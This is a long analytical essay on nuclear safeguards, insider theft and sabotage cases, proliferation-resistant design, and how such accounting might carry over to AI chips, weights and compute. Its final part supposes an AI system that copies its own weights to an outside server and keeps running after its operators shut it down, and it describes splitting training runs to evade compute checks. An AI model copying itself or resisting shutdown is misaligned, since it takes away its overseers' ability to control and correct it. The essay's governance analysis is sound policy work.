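More detailed advice is in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. It recommends the strictest protection for 2 kg or more of plutonium, or 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The document is not binding by itself, but a government can write it into national law. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, some supplier countries also use bilateral agreements to make INFCIRC/225 compulsory for the material they supply. The IAEA is updating its security guidelines again, according to The Foreign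 Service Journal (2026), and its experts will review a country's protection if the government asks.

### Which attackers must a plant defeat?

No operator can build a plant that would withstand every attack, so the government describes the attackers that the operator must be able to defeat. This description is called the design basis threat. Typically, police and intelligence services assess who might attack, and the regulator uses their assessment to specify the number of intruders, their weapons, tools and vehicles, and any help they have from an insider. The operator has to show that its barriers, alarms and guards would stop them. The government remains responsible for defending against anything stronger, such as a foreign army. The details of the design basis threat are usually secret.

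The IAEA says it leaves motives out when it plans inspections. A government's design basis threat, which describes the attackers that nuclear facilities must be protected against, depends on judgments about motives and on secret intelligence. This is less controversial than it would be in IAEA inspections because the government is protecting its own territory and does not have to treat all suspects equally.

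The security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, object that many security systems are designed to defeat only one insider. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapon-usable material, nobody rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. That database covers crimes outside the nuclear industry that researchers thought comparable, so the figure may not carry over. Stronger evidence comes from the nuclear industry itself, where in 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium.

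### Guarding against colleagues

An insider is someone who uses authorised access to steal, sabotage or help others do so. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They infer the same about the remaining cases because nobody at the plants involved had noticed anything missing.

Plants try to screen out such people by checking their backgrounds and watching for changes in behaviour. This misses employees who turn to crime years after they are hired, and honest ones who act under threat. One bank vault in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together, so in 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million.

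Other measures guard against bad employees who get through vetting. The plant can limit each person's access to the areas their job requires and search people as they leave. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the material. Under separation of duties, the person who handles the material does not also keep the accounts, so a thief needs a colleague to falsify them. The accounts can then reveal a theft that the guards and detectors missed.

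These measures often work less well in practice than on paper. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because fumes from the building next door set it off, so every employee would have known which day to choose for a theft. Researchers who studied 120 types of seal defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average, without the usual checks revealing it. This should worry safeguards inspectors too, since a government has much longer than a thief to work on a seal.

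False alarms are another problem. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American weapons site in Tennessee. They set off several alarms and then hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. A new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently stopped investigating alarms.

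Adding guards does not necessarily help, because guards are insiders too. In one database, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

### A jar on the balcony

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, worked with uranium enriched to 90 per cent. In 1992 inflation was destroying the value of his salary, and he read in a newspaper that people had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. He filled small glass vials with uranium powder while his colleagues were out smoking, and carried them home in his bag over about four months. He kept the powder in a jar on his balcony.

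Smirnov describes his method in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 American television interview whose title has his first name wrong. The plant accepted that about 3 per cent of the uranium would be lost in processing. A careful worker lost less, so Smirnov could keep the difference, about 1 per cent a month, and the books would still look normal. "I weighed it myself and accounted for it myself," he said. The exits had no detectors, and nobody searched his bag.

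Investigators later weighed his haul at 1,538 grams. He had hoped to sell it for about $500, two years' pay, and buy a refrigerator and a gas stove. On his way to Moscow to find a buyer, he met neighbours on the station platform. The police, who were after the neighbours for stealing batteries, arrested the whole group and found the uranium in his bag. He got three years' probation.

This was diversion into material unaccounted for (MUF) by one man. It would have been nearly invisible to the IAEA even if its inspectors had been responsible for Luch, because 1.5 kg is only about a twentieth of one significant quantity (SQ). Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an analysis from the American laboratory Sandia, counts 25 to 30 separate removals. Camp thinks a two-person rule, better physical security and a stronger security culture would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. That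 seems right, since Smirnov depended on being alone with the uranium. He was not the only thief. A Russian article on the PBS website mentions about ten criminal cases in four years in which thieves exploited gaps in accounting and storage.

### Two kilograms in three days

American accounting rules for weapon-usable material are much stricter than the IAEA's goals. They are in Part 74 of the federal regulations on energy and apply to private companies with a licence from the nuclear regulator, the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* measures such material in "formula kilograms":

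formula kilograms = kg of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (kg of plutonium + kg of uranium-233)

The threshold is five formula kilograms, which can be 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium. The main requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material*. In the table, the American times apply to material that could go straight into a bomb and that one person could carry away unnoticed:

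| | American rule | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 5 kg | 25 kg |
| Time to detect a loss during processing | 3 working days | 1 month |
| Time to detect a loss from a vault | 30 days | 1 month |
| Detection probability | 95% in processing, 99% for stored items | Varies by state; 90, 50 and 20% are common |
| Full inventory | Every 6 months | Usually once a year |

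For larger items and less directly usable material, the operator has seven days during processing and sixty days in a vault. It must also look for trends in successive balances that might reveal a slow theft.

If the estimated loss exceeds the threshold, the operator must normally suspend the affected processing until it has dealt with the alarm, and tell the NRC within 24 hours. If it discovers an actual theft, it must tell the NRC within one hour, according to the NRC's *Description of Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 74*.

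A national regulator can demand this because the operator is supposed to be on its side. The operator's staff are on site every day and can use the plant's own instruments, whereas IAEA inspectors have to travel from Vienna. The regulator can order a shutdown that the IAEA would have to request. The suspect is also weaker, because one or two dishonest employees cannot falsify every record the way a government might.

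The response to a loss is also faster at home, where a guard can lock the gate and search people without waiting for the Board of Governors to vote. But three working days is far too slow to stop someone who can reach the car park in ten minutes, so the accounts mostly help to confirm a theft and start the search. Bunn and Sagan compare searching for material that has left the site to looking for a needle in a haystack.

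Domestic checks can also be simpler, even when more of them are needed. The operator's staff need only confirm that each can is in its place with the seal intact, while an IAEA inspector who distrusts the operator has to measure at least some of the contents. In the earlier store of 1,000 cans, each holding 0.5 kg of plutonium, a loss of 2 kg amounts to only four cans. For a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, the operator has to check about 684 cans within 30 days. The IAEA's 134 checks gave a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg.

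The comparison makes the American rules look somewhat better than they are, because they exempt reprocessing plants, where material is hardest to account for. The rules limit the standard error to 0.1 per cent of the active inventory. For the plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the active inventory over half a year would be roughly the 4,000 kg it takes in plus the 4,000 kg it ships. If the rules applied there, they would allow a standard error of 8 kg, so the smallest loss the plant could reliably detect would be about 26 kg, or thirteen times the threshold.

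The American rules might have caught Smirnov, but not within three days. He took far less than 5 kg in total, so the test for sudden losses would have missed him. Camp puts his theft at 1 per cent of the plant's material, which implies a total of about 150 kg. If an American plant received and shipped that much between inventories, its standard error could be at most 0.3 kg, and it would have to investigate any discrepancy above about 0.9 kg. Smirnov's 1.5 kg would have exceeded that threshold at the next inventory, although he might already have finished by then.

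The rules also require the accounting system to detect falsification by any single employee, or by certain pairs of employees in accounting and security. They are not written for the case in which the whole company is cheating, which some people suspected at Apollo, Pennsylvania.

### The valve at Doel

Accounting cannot detect sabotage, because a saboteur need not remove any material. On 5 August 2014 someone at the Doel nuclear power station, near Antwerp in Belgium, opened a valve meant for draining oil from the fourth reactor's turbine in a fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine ran dry and was badly damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically.

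The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. All the uranium was where it should have been, so a safeguards inspector would have had nothing to report. The early estimate for repairs was €30 million, but BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, later put the total cost of the repairs and the outage at nearly €140 million. The reactor restarted on 19 December.

World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that, within a week of the shutdown, the Belgian regulator thought a worker had probably caused it on purpose. Investigators eventually agreed that the saboteur was an employee or contractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. They also found locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. But no camera covered the valve, and the plant introduced a two-person rule for sensitive areas only after the incident. The Brussels Times'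 *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the inquiry closed after seven years without naming a suspect. The operator, Electrabel, says in *Doel 4* that it later added cameras and locks, tightened access controls and closed some areas to staff.

The motive is unknown too. Investigators considered terrorism, but Bunn and Sagan note that many nuclear saboteurs seem to have wanted to send management a message. They also criticise the IAEA for defining an insider as someone with malicious intent, because some people do great damage through terrible judgment. In Lithuania, for example, a worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant allegedly put a virus into its control system to show that security needed improving, and hoped for a reward.

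### The same books, different readers

Safeguards and nuclear security use the same basic data. The United States calculates "inventory difference" the same way the IAEA calculates material unaccounted for (MUF). Paragraph 7 of the model comprehensive safeguards agreement requires the state to maintain a national accounting system, which can alert the government to a theft and also supply the state's reports to the IAEA. Paragraph 68 requires the state to send the IAEA a special report promptly if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material.

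Nuclear operators routinely share the lessons of accidents and near misses with plants in other countries, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable sharing after thefts and sabotage. The IAEA does keep a database of incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material, to which governments report voluntarily. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents in it from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. But only 32 of the 145 participating states reported in 2024, according to UN News' *Alarming trends in nuclear material trafficking highlight urgent security gaps* (2025). The other 113 may have had no incidents, or may have chosen not to report them.

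A government that conceals a theft could escape both systems. Suppose an employee steals 1 kg of plutonium by emptying two of the store's 1,000 cans, and ministers leave the books unchanged to avoid a scandal. The IAEA's 134 checks would probably miss both empty cans, so other countries would have no warning. If inspectors did find one, the false records would look the same as if the state had diverted the plutonium itself.

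The physical protection convention does little to prevent this. Article 5 requires a state to inform only the countries it considers to be concerned by a theft, and to inform the IAEA "where appropriate". Under Article 6, a state need not share information that would endanger its security or the protection of the material (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

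The convention does not cover military material. The Swedish research institute SIPRI attributes this to strong opposition from some of the nuclear-armed members. Comprehensive safeguards do not cover weapon stocks either, although these make up about two-thirds of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. No international body is therefore responsible for detecting whether any of that material goes missing.

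## Can a nuclear plant be designed to resist misuse?

Since the 1970s, engineers have asked whether a nuclear plant's design could supplement guards and inspectors by making the material inside harder to turn into a bomb. The IAEA and the U.S. Department of Energy each ran a large study of the question in that decade. According to the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011), both concluded that no technical arrangement would stop a state determined to have nuclear weapons.

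Engineers now aim for the more modest goal of proliferation resistance. Experts at a 2002 IAEA meeting in Como, Italy, defined it as the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes a state from diverting nuclear material, producing it in secret or misusing the technology to get a nuclear explosive. The IAEA published the definition in its report STR-332, and specialists still use it, as Scherer does in *Application of INPRO Methodology to FRs and AFCs*, a 2025 conference paper on fast reactors. The US National Academies' *Glossary and Acronyms* warns that people often misread "proliferation resistant" as "proliferation proof".

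STR-332 divides the barriers into two kinds. Intrinsic features, such as fuel too radioactive to handle, result from the technical design. Extrinsic measures, such as treaties, inspections and guards, result from states' decisions and commitments. But in the wording reprinted in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a design feature that makes inspection easier also counts as intrinsic, even if it does nothing to hinder a bomb-maker.

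### Radiation, heat and dilution

Spent fuel is dangerous to approach because fission leaves highly radioactive fragments in it. The National Academies' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* explains that from five years to a century after the fuel leaves the reactor, most of the gamma radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. An assembly therefore emits about an eighth as much gamma radiation at 95 years as it did at five. Most of the plutonium is still there, so the fuel gets easier to misuse as it ages.

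To get plutonium from spent fuel, a thief would have to move an object weighing around 660 kg, with heavy shielding, and then separate the plutonium in a shielded plant. By contrast, one person can carry enough separated plutonium for a crude bomb without immediate injury (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Excess Plutonium Disposition*, 2015). Radiation delays a state much less. By the IAEA's estimates of conversion time, a state that already has a reprocessing plant needs roughly three to ten weeks longer to make bomb parts from spent fuel than from unirradiated plutonium compounds.

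After the Cold War, the National Academies proposed making surplus weapon plutonium about as hard to get at as the plutonium in spent fuel. Their panel counted only barriers in the material itself. It left out the shipping cask because a thief could cut or blast the lid off within minutes. Even so, the National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard* says that spent fuel is not "self protecting" enough to do without guards.

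The second barrier is the mix of plutonium isotopes. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-238 and plutonium-240 it contains. Plutonium-238 produces heat, which can damage the explosives around a bomb's core. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Isotopes that fission readily make up about 94 per cent of weapon-grade plutonium, about 70 per cent of plutonium from ordinary power reactors, and 43 per cent of "deep-burn" plutonium, which has been through a reactor repeatedly. The Generation IV International Forum nevertheless considers all three usable in a bomb.

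The IAEA ignores these differences in its conversion times, so officially the isotopes don't delay a state at all. In practice they complicate the bomb's design, but a state can work on that in advance. A state can also avoid the problem by taking fuel out of its reactor early. A thief has to accept whatever plutonium is in the store and probably has less skill, but may be content with a weak and unreliable bomb. The isotopes therefore look like a poor defence against either a state or a thief.

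Dilution is a better barrier, at least against thieves. A reactor that runs on thorium produces uranium-233, which a chemist can separate from the thorium. If the fuel also contains enough uranium-238, the chemist gets a mixture of the two uranium isotopes, which no ordinary chemical process can separate. A bomb-maker then needs an enrichment plant. The Generation IV methodology reproduces IAEA figures for conversion time, which are 7 to 10 days for uranium-233 metal and one year for uranium diluted to below 20 per cent. Dilution can thus delay a state with an enrichment plant by most of a year, and a thief without centrifuges could not use the material. However, uranium-238 turns into plutonium in the reactor, so the spent fuel contains a second bomb material.

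### Scoring a design

The Generation IV International Forum, in which governments cooperate on new types of reactor, wanted a way to compare such features across whole plants. Analysts using its methodology first describe the attacker, including its aims, abilities and strategy. They don't estimate how likely an attack is. They then list the routes the attacker could take, from acquiring the material to processing it and making the weapon, and rate each route on six measures:

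| Measure | Example yardstick | Very low resistance | Very high resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the attempt fails for technical reasons | 0–5% | 95–100% |
| Cost | Yearly share of the military budget | 0–5% | Over 100% |
| Time | From the first step to usable material | Under 3 months | Over 30 years |
| Material | Type obtained | Highly enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium |
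| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards detect the attempt | 0–5% | 95–100% |
| Inspection efficiency | Gigawatt-years of electricity per inspector-day | Under 0.01 | Over 0.3 |

A route usually has several steps, and inspectors may notice any of them. If the chances of detection are independent, the chance for a route with three steps is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of noticing that a state has taken spent fuel, a 10 per cent chance of noticing the transport, and a 20 per cent chance of finding the hidden plant where it extracts the plutonium. The chance that they detect at least one of these is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 71 per cent, which is "medium" on the methodology's scale. The 20 per cent figure for finding the hidden plant would be little more than a guess.

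Analysts do not combine the six ratings into one score, because they would have to know, for example, how much extra a government would pay to lower its risk of being caught. They can rule out a route only if another one is at least as attractive to the attacker on every measure. As a result, a minister often can't use the method to determine which of two reactors is safer. The ratings also go out of date, because states learn and technical difficulty falls.

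A separate assessment of theft and sabotage uses three measures: the attacker's chance of success, the harm a successful attack would cause, and the cost of protection. Risk is the chance of success multiplied by the harm.

### Reprocessing without pure plutonium

The standard reprocessing method, PUREX, produces separated plutonium. In the 2000s American researchers were considering alternatives that leave the plutonium mixed with uranium or other elements, hoping the product would be less useful for bombs. *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (Bari, Cheng and colleagues, 2009) tested this by using the Generation IV methodology to compare PUREX with COEX, pyroprocessing and a family of processes called UREX+. The study assumed a state that had no nuclear weapons, had accepted full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, and wanted one significant quantity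 (SQ) of plutonium.

The alternatives were at most slightly better than PUREX against this state, and three UREX+ variants, which leave the plutonium mixed only with neptunium, were no better. A government able to run such a plant could easily finish the separation elsewhere or alter the plant to do it. If it prepared beforehand and then openly broke its treaty commitments, altering the plant would take a few days to a few weeks.

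Thieves would have more trouble because they would need extra time, money and skill to extract pure plutonium. Some of the mixtures are also hotter, more radioactive and bulkier to carry. But the radiation would probably not stop someone willing to be injured, and all the products still need the strictest class of protection.

Bari and colleagues also warn that several of the alternatives create measurement problems that PUREX does not have. Inspectors already have trouble detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant that handles thousands of kilograms a year. If the mixture is harder to measure, they could be less likely to notice a diversion, even with a slightly better intrinsic barrier. The study recommended restricting reprocessing to a few states with strong non-proliferation records and developing better safeguards.

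### A tomb that inspectors can check

Safeguards-by-design aims instead to make the plant easier to inspect. Designers consult inspectors early and leave room for their cameras, seals and instruments, but the plant may be just as easy to misuse.

Finland's spent-fuel repository, Onkalo, is an example. Its operator, Posiva, will seal spent fuel in canisters and bury them in bedrock on the island of Olkiluoto. Inspectors cannot practicably open a canister to remeasure the fuel once it is underground, so they have to verify the fuel before Posiva seals it in, and then maintain continuity of knowledge for as long as the plutonium is a concern. If the builders had ignored this, inspectors might have had to interrupt the work later to install equipment in places too radioactive to enter.

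The IAEA started a project on the site in 2012, long before there was any fuel to inspect. *Safeguards by Design at the Encapsulation Plant in Finland* (2014) describes planning for safeguards while the plant that fills the canisters was still being designed. According to *Getting ready for final disposal of spent fuel in Finland*, IAEA and European inspectorates worked with the Finnish authorities from the earliest stages. The IAEA expects this early work to let all three carry out their checks without disrupting operations.

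No country had run such a plant under a comprehensive safeguards agreement before. Moring and Honkamaa, in *Achieving Safeguards Objectives for the Encapsulation Plant and Geological Repository in Finland*, expected Finland's to open by 2025. Kraev (2025), in *Finland Completes Key Trial For World's First Deep Geological Nuclear Waste Repository*, reports a trial run in which Posiva sealed five canisters and moved them 430 metres underground. But in June 2026, according to Terra Daily, the repository still had no operating licence, and the hope was to start around the end of the year. It is therefore too soon to say how well the inspection arrangements work in routine use.

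These arrangements would not physically prevent Finland from digging up the canisters, but digging would be slow, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it.

### Small reactors, more places to look

Safeguards-by-design is most useful for reactors that nobody has built yet. Engineers are working on more than 80 designs for small modular reactors, which produce up to 300 megawatts of electricity and are built largely in factories. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) warns that small reactors could multiply the number of sites that need inspectors and guards.

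The inspection efficiency measure shows the effect. Suppose a check takes ten inspector-days a year at any reactor. A 1,200-megawatt reactor running all year then generates 0.12 gigawatt-years per inspector-day, which counts as high resistance. If six 200-megawatt reactors at separate sites replace it, each generates only 0.02, which counts as low. The small reactors would get this rating even if their fuel were no easier to misuse.

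Some new designs also make the counting harder. In a pebble-bed reactor, the fuel is many small balls that move through the core while it runs. In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is usually a liquid, so inspectors do not have the fuel assemblies they are used to counting. The National Academies add that existing safeguards methods do not suit thorium and uranium-233. Many designs would use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, which is more attractive to a bomb-maker than ordinary reactor fuel.

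The National Academies want developers to share design information with the IAEA early. They also want the United States to use its voluntary offer to let the agency practise on new American reactors, so that inspectors gain experience before other countries build them.

Researchers are still working out how to measure resistance in these reactors. At the 2025 IAEA meeting where Scherer presented her paper, Chirayath, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described a project that assesses only the intrinsic features of advanced reactors and fuel cycles. Such an assessment could help a designer choose between two fuels, but it would not cover whether anyone could inspect the plant.

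### What a delay is worth

The obvious objection to intrinsic features is that the state owns the plant, so its engineers can rebuild the equipment, change the fuel and extract the material the designers tried to make inaccessible. The findings on reprocessing support this objection, and few specialists claim that design could replace inspection.

They reply that inspection needs time to work. A diversion has to be detected and answered before the material can be converted into weapon components, so any design feature that slows conversion helps.

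The reply is correct, but for reprocessing plants the gain is too small. If a state expelled the inspectors, everyone would know at once. Altering the plant might take three weeks, and turning the plutonium into metal parts another one to three, so governments would have six weeks at most to respond. The IAEA's Board took more than four months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance in 2005, and almost fifteen months after its finding of June 2025. Bari and colleagues themselves doubted that the IAEA or the Security Council could negotiate a response in time.

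A longer delay, such as the year for diluted uranium-233, would be more useful, provided someone notices when it begins. If a state enriches the uranium in an undiscovered plant, the year passes without anyone being alerted. Intrinsic features can also help with detection, because a state that altered a declared plant to separate pure plutonium would be making conspicuous changes at a site under inspection.

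Another reason the National Academies wanted barriers in the material itself was that fences and guards do little to stop the government that pays for them. That government can send the guards home and unlock the vault the same day, but if the plutonium is inside spent fuel, it still has to reprocess the fuel to extract the plutonium.

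## What would be counted if the hazard were an AI system?

The IAEA's quantities, deadlines and inventories are all based on the assumption that anyone who wants a bomb must first get kilograms of uranium or plutonium. Applying the same design to an AI system would require finding something else for inspectors to count.

### An AI system as the suspect

Suppose a company uses an AI system to maintain its computers. Without instructions, the system copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a rented server. Some days later, the staff decide to replace the system and shut it down, but the copy keeps running and they don't know where it is. This is an example of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

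If a foreign intelligence service had stolen an AI system's weights, or a criminal had used the system to break into a bank, a person would still be directing the system. Those cases are misuse, and they resemble the diversion and theft that safeguards and nuclear security already deal with.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions of "loss of control" in use and found no consensus. A practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, is stricter because it requires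 the system to be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

An inspector would find the definition in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) easiest to apply. Under it, an operator has lost control if the system does something the operator did not authorise, the action changes something outside the system, and no safeguard stops the change. A forbidden plan or a blocked attempt does not count. Like the IAEA's 2001 definition of diversion, it does not depend on motive. But it puts a trivial breach in the same class as an escaped copy of the system. It also leaves out passive loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as people handing important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or fear falling behind competitors.

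### Four candidates

A significant quantity (SQ) of plutonium is a usable unit because a plutonium bomb needs the material, the material is conserved, inspectors can measure it, and they know roughly how much is dangerous. An AI system depends on chips, on the computing work that went into training it (compute, counted in arithmetic operations), on its weights, and on the copies of it that are running. None of these passes all four tests:

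| | Necessary? | Conserved? | Measurable? | Known dangerous amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, once inspectors have found them | No |
| Training compute | Yes, to create the model | No, training uses it up | Indirectly, from chips, time and records | No |
| Weights | Yes | No | File size yes, number of copies no | No, one copy may be enough |
| Running copies | Yes | No | Only on monitored chips | No |

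### The books still balance

A trained model is a computer file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives about the same size for the top models whose weights are public. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can move a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in about 13 minutes.

Suppose a data centre enters this file in a ledger, as a nuclear plant would enter a can of plutonium. The opening stock is one copy. Someone copies the file to a server abroad without recording a shipment. At the end of the year, the inspector finds one copy in the data centre, identical to the original down to the last bit:

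material unaccounted for = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

If someone had taken the plutonium, the inspector would have found an empty can.

Even an honest operator would have trouble stating the opening stock of model copies. Barnett points out that developers train a large model as many instances on different machines and save many intermediate versions, so ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. If the developer later deletes the model, nobody can reliably verify that every copy is gone.

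The weapon designs in the Khan network's files were just as easy to copy, but anyone who had them still needed highly enriched uranium to build a weapon. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel, because it lets a person with moderate expertise skip training, the most expensive step. That person still needs chips to run the model. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

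One alternative is to monitor the data that leaves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the protected area where a developer keeps its weights, along with a running account of outbound traffic. At a limit of 250,000 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take a year to leave. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the operator needs to let through. This approach is closer to a radiation detector at a plant gate than to accountancy, since it measures what leaves and cannot detect copies already outside.

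Counting running copies would be no easier, because an operator can start or stop thousands of them in minutes and an inventory would soon be out of date. But every copy has to run on chips, and the number of chips is limited.

### Chips behave most like material

A chip cannot be in two places at once, it can carry a serial number, and nobody can duplicate it without a very advanced factory. The supply chain is also narrow. Sastry and colleagues note that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium".

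Sastry and colleagues liken training a model to enriching uranium, which makes a chip the counterpart of a centrifuge. An inspector who counts centrifuges learns how fast a country could enrich uranium, but not what it has enriched. Similarly, chip accounts would show who could train or run a large model, but not what the model does.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with detailed rules for such accounts. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would measure computing power in H100s, data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s into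 a declared facility and register the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

Most of this resembles nuclear material accounting. The register should match the stock exactly, as it should for fuel assemblies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar global register. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

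Finding undeclared chips is the harder part. Scher and colleagues expect that a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would be about 5,000 chips.

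### From chips to operations

Existing rules count mainly the operations that go into training a model. The draft treaty uses both units:

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The model presumptively poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 operations, and the model can produce text, images or video | It normally counts as general-purpose AI |
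| MIRI draft, new models | 10^24 operations | Ban |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10^23 operations | Ban |
| MIRI draft, smaller training runs | 10^22 operations | Prior approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Declared facility, inspection |

For comparison, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The EU's presumption is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute.

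The number of chips and how long they run limit how many operations they can perform. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision format, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. For an undeclared cluster of this size, that delay gives the register a purpose similar to that of conversion time in nuclear safeguards. The 5,000 smuggled chips would reach the banned level in a little over two days. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could in theory do the same work in 11 minutes.

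The draft's limit protects much less against someone who already has the weights. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model would fit on a cluster that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues want to stop a dangerous model from being trained because they know their controls come too late once it exists.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips had been used for. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. This is difficult at the largest sites because of their size, as it is at large reprocessing plants. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of a month's work at Colossus 2, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 4 × 10^25 operations, or 38 times the threshold for the draft's ban.

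Counters built into the chips could help, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the users in those tests were not trying to hide anything. An operator could also split a job into smaller ones. Ansari reports a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. The nuclear counterpart is a state that takes a little plutonium from each of several plants.

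### Why the number ages

The critical mass of plutonium in a given form does not change over time. Weapon designers learned to make bombs with less plutonium, but they only reduced the amount from about 6 kg to 1 or 2 kg. By contrast, the compute needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability keeps falling as training methods improve, and nobody knows how far it can fall.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, from estimates ranging from 2 to 400, and warns that the method is unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets sixtyfold, partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability.

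If a dangerous model took 10^25 operations to train today, it would become possible to train one within the draft treaty's limits after these periods:

| Yearly reduction | Below the ban (10^24) | Below monitoring (10^22) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

The lower estimates have less support than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites three of them, in which the required compute halves every six to eight months. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about the cost of running models rather than training them.

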